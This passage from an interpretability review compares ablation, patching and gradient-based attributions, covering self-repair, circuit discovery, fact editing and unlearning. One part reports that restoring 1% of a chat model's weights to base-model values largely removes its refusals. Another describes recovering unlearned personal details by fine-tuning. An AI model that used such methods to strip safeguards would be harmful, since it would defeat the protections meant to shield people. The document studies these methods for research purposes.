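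Measurements made only on the intact model are poor at finding these backups. Gong and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a backup head above a non-backup head, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. In the intact model, ablating one head at a time scored 0.60 and the best gradient-based method scored 0.67. They then ablated each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and ranked the heads by how much their effect had grown. This scored 0.94. A gradient-based estimate using the same two states scored almost exactly the same. Comparing the model with and without the name movers therefore made a large difference to finding backups, while the choice between ablation and gradients made very little.

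They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a useless component in the intact model, with the same activation, slope and ablation effect.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, a larger model from Google DeepMind, when it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's preferred answer. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to that logit, with all later components held fixed. The total effect is how far the logit falls when the layer is ablated and later components can respond.

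For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation should also disrupt whatever depends on the missing layer. After McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer of attention heads, a later attention layer often contributed more, which they compared to the mythical Hydra growing new heads. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less once the attention layer that supported the answer was gone. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

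It isn't clear why models compensate for removed layers, since nobody removes layers in ordinary use. Earlier researchers suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but Chinchilla 7B was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks a component, which would favour networks that can compensate.

Ablating a whole layer is drastic, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on a million tokens of ordinary training text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, mostly for heads in later layers. It was rarely complete and varied greatly from one token to the next. For some heads with large direct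 contributions, the size of the contribution had no clear relationship to the effect of removing the head. On some tokens, the model did better without the ablated head.

Perhaps 30% of the measured self-repair came from rescaling, without any response from later heads or MLP blocks. Just before the model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by the stream's overall size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, and dividing by a smaller number makes everything that remains larger. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, of which one head contributes 0.5. If removing the head shrinks the stream by 2%, the remaining 14.5 becomes 14.8, and the logit falls by 0.2 instead of 0.5. Zero ablation can distort the stream's size so much that removing a head that supported the right token raises that token's logit.

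### Is the compensation there all along?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of the mechanism behind "self-repair" is already present in the undamaged model, rather than starting up when something breaks. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then moved these neurons step by step from their normal values to the values they take on the opposite statement, and measured how the contributions of 81 later neurons and directions changed.

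Of the 81 contributions, 68 changed roughly in a straight line with the core neurons' signal, whereas a backup with a threshold would show no change at first and then a bend. Of these 68, 52 contributed less to the correct verdict as the signal grew stronger and more as it weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the results at two intermediate settings fairly well. In the GPT-2 circuit for names, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. Even Gong and colleagues' backup heads were already contributing 0.57 before any name movers were removed, and their response grew as more were removed.

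Patrawala, Feng and colleagues found something similar between neighbouring layers in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). In five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added to the residual stream. This happens on nearly every token of ordinary text, with nothing ablated. When they strengthened or weakened the earlier layer's contribution, the correction changed almost in proportion.

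Removal and sensitivity give matching results when compensation is linear. Suppose a head adds $g$ to a logit and a later component subtracts $0.7g$. The total is $0.3g$, so the slope with respect to $g$ is 0.3 and removing the head changes the logit by $0.3g$. Both measures understate the head's direct contribution by the same proportion. A component can be both sensitive and unnecessary only if the strength of the compensation changes as the component's output changes, as with the invented backup. If Ahmad and colleagues' results hold generally, such cases may be less common than the name "self-repair" suggests. However, apart from the GPT-2 circuit, they tested only one task at one token, and the responses were linear only within the normal range of values. Outside that range, where zero-ablated values often fall, the responses levelled off.

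### How much self-repair hides

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how the hidden share depends on model size. They tested six Pythia models, all trained on the same data, on the same kind of sentence about two names. In each model, they removed enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to eliminate about 0.8 logits of direct contribution.

| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the output | Share hidden |
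|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smallest models compensated for the whole loss and slightly more, while the two largest compensated for about a third of it. One reason is that the models contain suppression heads, which lower the score of the name the model is about to predict. These heads normally lower the right answer's logit by 1.1 in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest. When the signal for the retrieved name weakens, the heads suppress it less, which can raise the right answer's score much more in the smallest model.

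The largest model still compensated. When Gupta and colleagues held its suppression heads and the most responsive other heads at their normal outputs, the model's output fell by 1.02, more than the contribution they had removed.

Extrapolating from this to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would be rash. The hidden share of the loss depends on more than model size, since it was about 70% for Chinchilla 7B on factual questions and 32% for the Pythia model of nearly the same size on names. Across these studies it ranges from about a third to more than the whole loss, and it also varies between prompts, so researchers have no typical share they could use to correct a measured removal effect.

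Self-repair also occurs when components are damaged but not removed. Gupta and colleagues very coarsely rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in the smallest model, which left the heads working but less accurate. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. Rounding resembles fine-tuning more closely than ablation does, although fine-tuning also changes the components that would compensate for the damage.

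### Patching and ablation

Patching and ablation can disagree even when every slope is constant and nothing compensates. This follows from Khemais's theorem about networks whose components simply add their contributions. On input $x$, each component $i$ adds an amount $\alpha_i(x)$ of a fixed vector to the residual stream. A linear readout turns the stream into a score, and the sign of the score decides the answer. Let $\beta_i$ be how far one unit of the component's output moves the score. If an experimenter works on a run with input $b$, using a second run with input $a$ as the source for patching, the score changes by

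$$\text{patching: } \beta_i\,[\alpha_i(a)-\alpha_i(b)] \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(b)$$

The sensitivity to the component's output is $\beta_i$. The effects of patching and ablation each equal this slope times a different distance, so the size of one effect does not limit the size of the other.

In the simplest version of Khemais's example, two components each contribute −½ on input $b$ and +1 on input $a$. The score is −1 on $b$ and 2 on $a$, so the network gives opposite answers. Patching one component from $a$ into $b$ changes the score from −1 to ½ and flips the answer. Ablating one component on $b$ changes the score to −½, and the answer stays the same. As with the two refusal heads in the earlier example, each component is sufficient but not necessary. The same construction works with any larger number of components. The network has no self-repair, though an experimenter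 who saw only these results might suspect it.

A component can also matter under ablation but not under patching. If it contributes 5 on both inputs, patching it does nothing, while ablating it lowers the score by 5. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes a more complicated case in Qwen, a family of language models from Alibaba. Ablating one attention head damaged the model's ability to add and subtract times, and restoring the head's activation repaired most of the damage. But copying the activation from an addition problem into a subtraction problem did not make the model add. It raised the score of the addition problem's answer, but by less than a control that copied the activation from a problem with the same operation. The head was therefore necessary for the task, but copying its activation did not transfer the choice between adding and subtracting.

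The theorem holds exactly only for the idealised network, because it assumes that deleting one component leaves the contributions of all the others unchanged. Self-repair shows that real models break this assumption. Khemais derives a formula for one such violation, in which removing an attention head changes what the MLP block in the same layer computes. In small transformers trained on an artificial task, the idealised model predicted the effects of ablation less accurately when this interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 ablations. A threshold that seemed to clearly separate good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 ablations failed in the other 25.

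*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) concludes that, in patching generally, the measured effect of patching one component includes its interactions with others. These interactions grow with the distance between the component's original activation and its replacement, and are negligible where the model's response is nearly linear between the two. Small changes are therefore easier to attribute to single components than large ones, but even an accurate account of many small changes may not predict the effect of removing a component.

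## How well do the two rankings agree in trained networks?

Published comparisons range from near-perfect agreement to none, partly because researchers have compared different things. Most compare the effect of removing or patching a component with a gradient-based estimate of that effect, which multiplies a slope by the size of the change. Agreement between the two means the estimate is accurate, but it doesn't mean that sensitive components are necessary, because a component with a shallow slope can have a large estimated effect if the change is large. Fewer studies compare removal with the slope alone, and Ye's covers only very small networks.

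### Estimates that match removal

"Optimal Brain Damage", an early paper, used curvature to estimate the effect of deleting weights, and its estimates worked well for the first 30% of weights deleted. Some researchers now find that simpler gradient-based scores are almost identical to the effects of ablating each component in turn, at least on the simple tasks that people usually study.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found excellent agreement in some cases and none in others. They examined two models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right" or deleting the text. Then they copied activations, one layer at a time, from the run with the original instruction into the run with the altered one, and measured how much closer the predicted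 movements came to a recorded demonstration. They compared these effects with the estimates from attribution patching.

In Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, the correlation between the effects estimated by attribution patching and the measured effects was 0.946. In the other model, π0.5, it was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero. The worst errors were in four layers of π0.5, where the estimates were close to zero or slightly positive but the measured effects were strongly negative. Leaving out these cases raised the correlation only to 0.097 and the rank correlation to 0.25, because attribution patching also underestimated the effects of most layers.

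The two models take in the instruction through different kinds of attention, but they also differ in other ways, so the study can't show why the method worked in only one of them. The figure of 0.946 combines results from different layers and different alterations. Some of the agreement may only reflect that certain alterations have larger effects than others under both methods, which would not show that the methods rank the layers alike.

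### Where the estimates go wrong

Language models mostly fall between these extremes. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching in 14 combinations of model and task, using models with up to 9 billion parameters. It compared the two methods' rankings of attention heads using Kendall's τ, which depends on how many pairs of heads both methods put in the same order. τ ranged from 0.35 in Pythia-410M to 0.72 in Gemma-2-2B on factual statements. If there are no ties, the methods agreed on the order of 68% and 86% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

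A ranking can be good overall and still have the wrong heads at the top. In Gemma-2-2B on factual statements, the five heads with the largest estimated effects included, on average, 47% of the true top five. The overlap was 88% for GPT-2 on sentences with two names and 31% for Pythia-410M on factual statements. The top of the ranking matters most to an auditor, who usually cares about the few most important components.

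Attribution patching keeps only the first term of a Taylor series. If patching changes an activation by $\delta$, the largest part of the error is usually the next term,

$$E \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H\,\delta$$

where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the activation. Like the curvature term in "Optimal Brain Damage", this grows with the square of the change. Zhang and Wang found a way to calculate it and add it back, which takes about three times as much computation as the ordinary estimate. These are the median errors for Pythia-410M:

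| What they patched | Attribution patching | With curvature added |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4% | 1% |
| Neurons' outputs | 4% | 4% |
| Neurons' inputs | 35% | 12% |
| Residual stream | 45% | 14% |

The ordinary estimate is good for single heads but bad for the whole residual stream, as Nanda also found. Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component, not from the component's own response. Their figures for single neurons suggest otherwise, because the error is eight times smaller for a neuron's output than for its input, and only the neuron's nonlinear function separates the two.

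Adding curvature can also increase the error. In Pythia-410M, on sentences with two names, it raised the error for the top five heads from 22% to 47%, because patching moved the activations too far for a second-order formula to be accurate. Dividing the change into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18%.

Kramár and colleagues designed their improved method, AtP*, to address two failures, saturated attention and effects that cancel. Zhang and Wang tested it on Pythia-410M, where it cut the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, but for neurons' inputs only from 35.2% to 33.8%. The small gain for neurons makes sense, since the fix for saturation applies to attention and not to the neurons' own nonlinear functions. Adding curvature did better on both (1.0% and 11.7%). However, Zhang and Wang had to write their own version of AtP*, and they describe its second fix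 differently from Kramár and colleagues, so the original might do better.

A few components often cause most of the error in attribution patching. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) give an example from GPT-2 in which four components account for 80% of it. They also tested Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons in each layer. Starting with the neurons that had the largest estimated effects, they replaced estimates with exact measurements until the total error was about 1% of the total effect. This took 32 measurements per layer for subject-verb agreement, 2,416 for sentences with two names, and 5,664 for factual statements. The method's accuracy on grammar is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on facts in the same model, and presumably no better a guide to its accuracy on refusal.

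The errors also tend to recur from one prompt to the next. In two Qwen models, Zhang and colleagues learned corrections from some factual prompts and applied them to others, which reduced the error in each head's average effect by 75 to 79%. But on sentences with two names, the same procedure increased the error by 52% in one of the models.

### Slopes at the end of training

A slope-based estimate is likely to fail if the output measure is the loss that training has already minimised. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained a tiny two-layer transformer five times on sequences of brackets, then compared attribution patching with the rise in loss after mean ablation. The correlations were −0.63, −0.22, −0.19, 0.11 and 0.59, so in three of the five networks the components with larger estimates tended to have smaller effects. The correlation across the layers of Pythia-70m was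 0.05. Six layers are too few for a precise correlation, but the estimates were also ten to a hundred times too small.

Integrated gradients raised the correlations to more than 0.9995 in the small networks and 0.98 in Pythia-70m. As McCann acknowledges, this had to happen. Adding up the slopes along the whole route, for one component at a time, gives the ablation effect by definition. The improvement confirms that the trouble came from using the slope at a single point, but it isn't independent evidence that sensitivity and ablation agree.

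Syed and colleagues describe a more extreme case, which arises when researchers measure an ablation's effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original outputs and the new ones. This divergence is at its minimum, zero, for the intact model, so every slope is also zero and attribution patching can't rank anything. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using task-specific measures, such as the difference between two logits. For refusal, an experimenter could similarly compare the logits of a word that begins a refusal and a word that begins an answer, but the average loss on the model's own safety-training data would be a poor choice.

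### Matching the replacement

An estimate also has to use the same replacement value as the ablation it is meant to predict. *FlyHack* (2026) tested this in an artificial visual system built on a map of real neural connections. When both the estimate and the ablation set connections to zero, the agreement between their effect sizes was 0.90 and 0.89 in two test cases. When the ablation instead used values from a different input, the agreement fell to 0.28 and −0.03. Recalculating the estimates for the new replacement raised it to 0.81 and 0.76. The most important connections ranked highly throughout, so the mismatch mainly affected the effect sizes.

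Integrated gradients did worse than the simpler estimate in *FlyHack* and reached only 0.12 in one case even with the matching replacement. This may be because researchers usually move all components together when calculating integrated gradients, which mixes interactions into each component's score. McCann's near-perfect results required moving each component separately, which takes far more computation in a large model.

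Even an accurate estimate can disagree with an ablation that uses a different replacement, because the effect of an ablation can depend on the replacement. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives an example from a small transformer whose workings are fully known. One of its connections carries only information about each token's position. Setting that connection to zero deletes information the model needs, but replacing its value with one from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both texts.

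### Slope alone against removal

Ye trained transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each model had four layers, with four attention heads and one MLP block per layer, for 20 components in all. The lists had three to seven numbers in training and eight to eleven in the tests. For every component, Ye compared the gradient norm of the loss, adjusted for the component's number of weights, with the fall in accuracy after ablation.

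With mean ablation, the rank correlation between ablation and sensitivity averaged 0.72 over nine networks that reversed lists, but only 0.27 over ten networks that sorted them. Zero ablation gave 0.73 and 0.34, so the choice of replacement doesn't explain the difference between the tasks. Correlations for individual sorting networks ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Much of that range could be chance, because a rank correlation based on 20 components has a standard error of roughly 0.23, about the same as the spread Ye found between sorting networks (0.24). The average of 0.27 is therefore better evidence than the one network with a clearly negative value.

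In the sorting networks, gradient norms were usually larger in early layers, averaging 0.172 for heads in the second layer and 0.052 for heads in the fourth. Ablation often gave the opposite order, and a head in the last layer could be essential despite its small gradient. Ye calls components that rank much higher by gradient than by ablation "Gradient Bloats", and those that rank much lower "Hidden Heroes".

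In the sorting networks, removing one Bloat at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 points, while removing them all together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye counted 35 attention heads as Bloats across the ten networks, or 3.5 per network. On that count, the individual losses add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss is about four times as large. This suggests that the remaining Bloats compensate when only one is removed. Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure comes from dividing it by the average loss for one Bloat instead of by the sum of the individual losses.

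It also casts doubt on Ye's conclusion that the gradient was the misleading measure. In the sorting networks, removing the top two Bloats lowered performance by 25.4 points on average, compared with 13.9 for the top two Hidden Heroes, although the results varied a lot between networks. The gradient norm had ranked the Bloats highly, and the networks did depend on them as a group, which ablating one component at a time had not shown. But for reversal, removing the Heroes lowered performance much more than removing the Bloats (36.4 points against 10.1).

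Ye compares sensitivity with necessity directly, but in networks thousands of times smaller than a modern language model. Ye expects the gap between the two to grow in larger models, which have more redundancy, but did not test any. The results don't count against attribution patching or other estimates of the effect of removal, because those estimates include how far an ablation moves each component, which a gradient norm leaves out.

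### Direct contributions in reward models

The study that introduced *reward-lens* reports even less agreement in two 8-billion-parameter reward models, but it compared patching with each component's direct contribution (the amount the component itself adds to the final score) rather than with slopes. The comparison covered 64 components in each model (32 attention layers and 32 MLP blocks).

| Quality judged | Skywork | ArmoRM |
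|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| Correctness | −0.26 | 0.13 |
| Safety | −0.07 | 0.08 |

Each rank correlation in the table comes from a single pair of answers. In Skywork's pair for helpfulness, the last MLP block made the largest direct contribution, 5.6 points, but patching the first MLP block had the largest effect, 30.3 points. In its pair for correctness, patching attention layers near the middle had the largest effects.

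Two differences between the measurements make these results less surprising. An early block influences the score mainly through later blocks, and its direct contribution leaves that influence out. The direct contribution also counted only what a component added at the last token, while patching replaced the component's output at every token. Replacing the first block's output throughout the text is close to replacing the text itself. Direct contributions are therefore an unreliable guide to the source of a reward model's preferences, but the low correlations are little evidence of how well slopes would have done.

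### Finding groups of components

Researchers often use these rankings to find a circuit, a small group of components that together produce a behaviour. They can then test the circuit by replacing everything outside it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) compared gradient-based scores with a slower procedure that patches connections one after another and discards those with little effect. The paper tested how well each method recovered circuits that researchers had already worked out by hand, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On sentences with two names, patching scored 0.87 and the gradient-based method scored 0.79. Patching also did better on two other tasks. Syed and colleagues later reported that attribution patching outperformed the slower procedure.

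The main current test is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that a form of integrated gradients had the best average result in the original benchmark, although gradient-based scores generally vary a lot between inputs. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method of the same name that has since taken first place, scoring 5.6 against the runner-up's 1.95.

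Matryoshka attribution learns its ranking by removing many components at once. At each step, it picks a random number $k$, keeps the $k$ highest-ranked components mostly intact, and mostly replaces the others with their values on a different text. It then adjusts the ranking to preserve the behaviour better. Arora and colleagues prove that after one training step, the ranking is on average equivalent to a form of integrated gradients. Further training lets the ranking reflect how components work together, which a slope for the intact model can't show.

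The benchmark score somewhat overstates the improvement, because it can rise far above 1 when a partial circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. On a second measure, which gives higher scores to small circuits that still produce the right answer, Matryoshka attribution sometimes scored slightly below integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues also found that the weaker gradient-based methods gave different results from theirs mainly for MLP blocks, and much less for attention heads.

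They also applied the method to refusal, this time ranking weights. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its base model and looked for the smallest set of weights that would stop the instruct model refusing if restored to their base-model values. They also ranked the same weights with a gradient-based method that averages slopes between the two models. With each method, they restored 1% of the weights.

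| Model | Harmful answers (score) | Following instructions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 2.6 | 74.7 | 81.0 |
| 1% restored, Matryoshka | 84.0 | 71.7 | 79.5 |
| 1% restored, gradient-based | 59.5 | 47.5 | 76.5 |

Restoring the weights chosen by either ranking removed much of the refusal, but restoring those chosen by the gradient-based one also did much more damage to the model's ability to follow instructions. In this case, the ranking learned from joint removals was clearly better than the one based on averaged slopes.

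Gradient-based methods can also disagree with each other. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied two of them to five language models and six tasks. The methods' scores for attention heads and MLP blocks had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less than one method's circuits for different tasks.

This overlap between tasks makes it hard to identify the parts behind one behaviour. With the same method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, but these changed from one example to the next. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. A component could therefore rank highly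 for refusal under both gradients and ablation even if the model needs it for almost everything.

### When to expect agreement

A gradient-based score should rank components much as ablation does if it includes the size of the change and assumes the same replacement value. The output measure also needs a gradient clearly different from zero at the starting point, which a logit difference usually has and a minimised loss does not. Finally, the change must be small enough for the gradient to stay roughly constant between the original and replacement values. This last condition holds more often for single attention heads than for the whole residual stream, and it depends on the task as much as on the model.

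Researchers can test this by removing some components and comparing the results with the estimates. The test should include randomly chosen components as well as the highest-ranked ones, because testing only the highest-ranked ones would miss important components whose estimates were too low. Neither ranking will reliably identify components that back each other up unless researchers also remove components in groups.

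For the slope alone to reliably rank components as removal does, removal must also move all the components by similar amounts. There is no general reason to expect this in networks. Slope and removal still agreed fairly well in Ye's reversal networks, but not in the sorting networks, which had the same design.

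## Does locating a behaviour show which weights to edit?

Removal effects and slopes both describe a network as training left it, but altering a behaviour means changing the weights. The most direct tests, on factual knowledge, mostly did not support choosing which weights to edit by finding the components responsible for a behaviour.

### Tracing and editing 652 facts

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising, in 2022 to find where a language model stores a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The experimenter then copies the outputs of a few neighbouring MLP blocks from the clean run into the noisy run. If this raises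 the probability to 0.462, it has restored half of what the noise removed, so the tracing effect is 0.5.

Meng and colleagues also devised ROME, which edits a fact by changing one weight matrix $W$ in one MLP block:

$$W' = W + uv^{\mathsf T}, \qquad W'x = Wx + (v\cdot x)\,u$$

Here $x$ is the activation that the matrix receives. ROME sets $v$ so that $v\cdot x$ is large for the Space Needle and small for other subjects, and $u$ so that the model gives the new answer. This change to the matrix is called a rank-one edit. Tracing effects were largest on average in early layers, so ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J's 28 layers by default.

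Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work better at the layers where tracing locates a fact. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J predicted correctly, they used ROME to insert a false answer, editing one layer at a time. If $p$ is the probability of the false answer before the edit and $p'$ is the probability after it, the edit's score is $(p'-p)/(1-p)$, so a perfect edit scores 1.

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on the facts that tracing located there. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers. Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

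These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because ROME's scores varied little between facts. ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to predict, and layer must explain 94.7% of the variance mostly because edits to the last layer failed. But tracing did little better when Hase and colleagues scored the edits on paraphrased prompts, where scores varied more. Layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in those scores, and tracing added 2.4 points.

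### Four other kinds of edit

Knowing where a fact is stored might help more with erasing it than with inserting a falsehood. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four variants of the editing task. They tested each with ROME, with a related method that spreads the edit over several layers, and with fine-tuning of one layer or five. In their example, the model knows that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain.

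| Task | Prompt | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added to variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Normal | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Give the answer that the model gives when the name is noisy | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
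| Fact forcing | Noisy | Make "Spain" more likely | 3.2 points |

Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which uses the same noisy prompt and has the same aim as tracing. Even there, always choosing an early or middle layer to edit would work better than choosing one from the tracing results. Fact forcing also has little practical use.

Like other denoising methods, causal tracing tests sufficiency, so these results are weaker evidence about necessity. To test necessity, Hase and colleagues set the outputs of five neighbouring MLP blocks to zero at the subject's tokens and measured how much of the right answer's probability was lost. The size of this loss didn't predict edit success either, with correlations near zero across layers. The tracing result also held in a second model, GPT2-XL, and on a second set of facts. Neither kind of localisation helped show which weights to edit, although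 zero ablation is the crudest test of necessity and they did not try a measure of sensitivity.

They suggest this happens because an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The explanation is plausible, since a large enough addition to the residual stream in one layer can outweigh a fact that several other layers supplied.

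### Choosing one layer for every fact

Tracing might pick a good layer to edit on average even if it can't predict which facts are easy to edit at a given layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing effects with editing success across the layers of two models that write by filling in masked words. In LLaDA, the layers with the largest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing still worked in later layers where tracing effects had declined.

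Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, found that one fixed layer per model usually edits nearly as well as the best layer for each fact. To find it without trying every layer, they used gradients. For each layer $L$ they calculated

$$\phi_L = \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{old answer}_i)\cdot\nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{new answer}_i)$$

where $\theta_L$ are the layer's weights and $\ell$ is the loss. The score is high when the old and new answers both have steep slopes for the same weights, in the same direction. In GPT-2 XL, on one set of questions, edits at the chosen layer scored 98.5%, compared with 85.4% at random layers. Causal tracing also beat random choice, and the gradient score's average lead over it in GPT-2 XL was only about 2%.

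This gives some support for using sensitivity to guide editing, but an older gradient-based method did much worse than causal tracing, and worse than random choice on the same questions. The successful score measures sensitivity to two particular answers and how the two relate. A layer's general sensitivity might not work as well.

### Steering truthfulness from random heads

Conversely, researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that they correctly located a behaviour. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests this inference using a method for making a model more truthful. The method trains a simple classifier on each attention head's activations to distinguish truthful answers from false ones. It then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers and shifts each head's output in the direction from its average activation on false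 answers to its average on truthful ones.

They applied it to Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and scored the answers for truthfulness and informativeness. The selected heads worked far better than random sets of 16 (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is located in those selected heads.

However, the method calculates its vectors from the same activations as its classifiers, so a head with a poor classifier probably also gets a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of truthful and untruthful answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the 16 selected heads worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but editing 16 random heads often worked as well. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that each matched full fine-tuning, none of which had an accurate classifier.

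A successful edit is evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made only if the same kind of edit would probably have failed elsewhere. Suppose that exactly one of the 1,024 heads controls truthfulness, and that editing it always works. If editing also works at 5 in 24 of the other heads, a success at one head raises the chance that it controls truthfulness from 1 in 1,024 to only about 1 in 214. Similarly, a driver can correct a car's pull to the left by turning the wheel even if the fault isn't in the steering.

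The single-head result needs slight qualification because, although each edit acted through one head's output, its strength depended on the activations of all 32 heads in the layer. The selected heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which test the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers rather than the text it writes. The classifiers measured decodability, so the experiment doesn't show how heads chosen by ablation or patching would have compared.

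### Edits that last

All these experiments measured whether an edit worked immediately. Unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest, must also hold up when someone rephrases the question or fine-tunes the model to bring the knowledge back. Localised unlearning trains only selected weights.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argued that causal tracing and attribution patching choose the wrong weights to edit. Suppose an early layer retrieves the fact that an athlete plays basketball and a late layer converts it into the next word. Retraining the late layer changes the answer to the usual prompt, but a multiple-choice question might still elicit the fact by another route. Guo and colleagues instead trained the MLP blocks that retrieve the fact. For sports, they chose the early layers where a classifier's accuracy at predicting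 the athlete's sport from the activations rose fastest.

In one test, researchers trained models to forget which athletes play basketball. The table gives the share of answers that still named the right sport.

| Weights trained | Usual prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup blocks | 0% | 11% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20% | 85% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0% | 77% |
| Random components | 95% | 82% |
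| All MLP blocks | 0% | 28% |
| All components | 0% | 20% |

Training the components chosen by attribution patching appears to work perfectly when forgetting is tested with the usual prompt, but it fails on multiple-choice questions. Training the fact-lookup blocks worked best, though training the whole model came fairly close. The random components are a poor comparison because training them caused almost no forgetting even on the usual prompt, possibly because Guo and colleagues reused the learning rate they had tuned for causal tracing.

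They also edited the models to associate individual athletes with different sports, retrained the models on the true answers for half of those athletes, and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the original knowledge returned after edits to components chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the fact-lookup blocks. However, training random components or the whole model worked about as well as training the fact-lookup blocks. The relearning test is therefore better evidence against using causal tracing to choose where to edit than for choosing the fact-lookup blocks in particular.

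The ideal test would use knowledge whose location is known. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained facts about fictitious authors into a random 10% of the vectors in which MLP blocks are thought to store facts, then ran unlearning on either those vectors or a different random 10%. Targeting the true location gave no significant advantage in any of 16 comparisons (all p > 0.3), which covered two models, four unlearning methods and two measures of the balance between forgetting and retaining.

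In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) also planted knowledge, the personal details of invented people, but they then tried to recover it after unlearning. They measured how well each unlearning method targeted the right weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A leading method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, yet it removed email addresses almost as well as an "oracle" that was given the location of the right weights and scored 0.915. To recover the removed details, they fine-tuned the models on other people's details and asked repeatedly for the removed ones. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO protected phone numbers and driver's licences equally well.

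These two studies conflict less than they seem to. Lee, Hwang and colleagues measured forgetting and retention straight after unlearning. Boglioni and colleagues also found that a method can succeed on that kind of measure while mostly missing the right weights. Editing the right weights showed an advantage only under attack, and only for some kinds of data. That advantage may not come entirely from location, because the oracle and SimNPO had different training objectives. A better test would apply one objective to the weights that hold the planted knowledge and to random ones, then try to restore the knowledge in both cases. Planted knowledge may also be easier to isolate than knowledge from ordinary training, which can update every weight.

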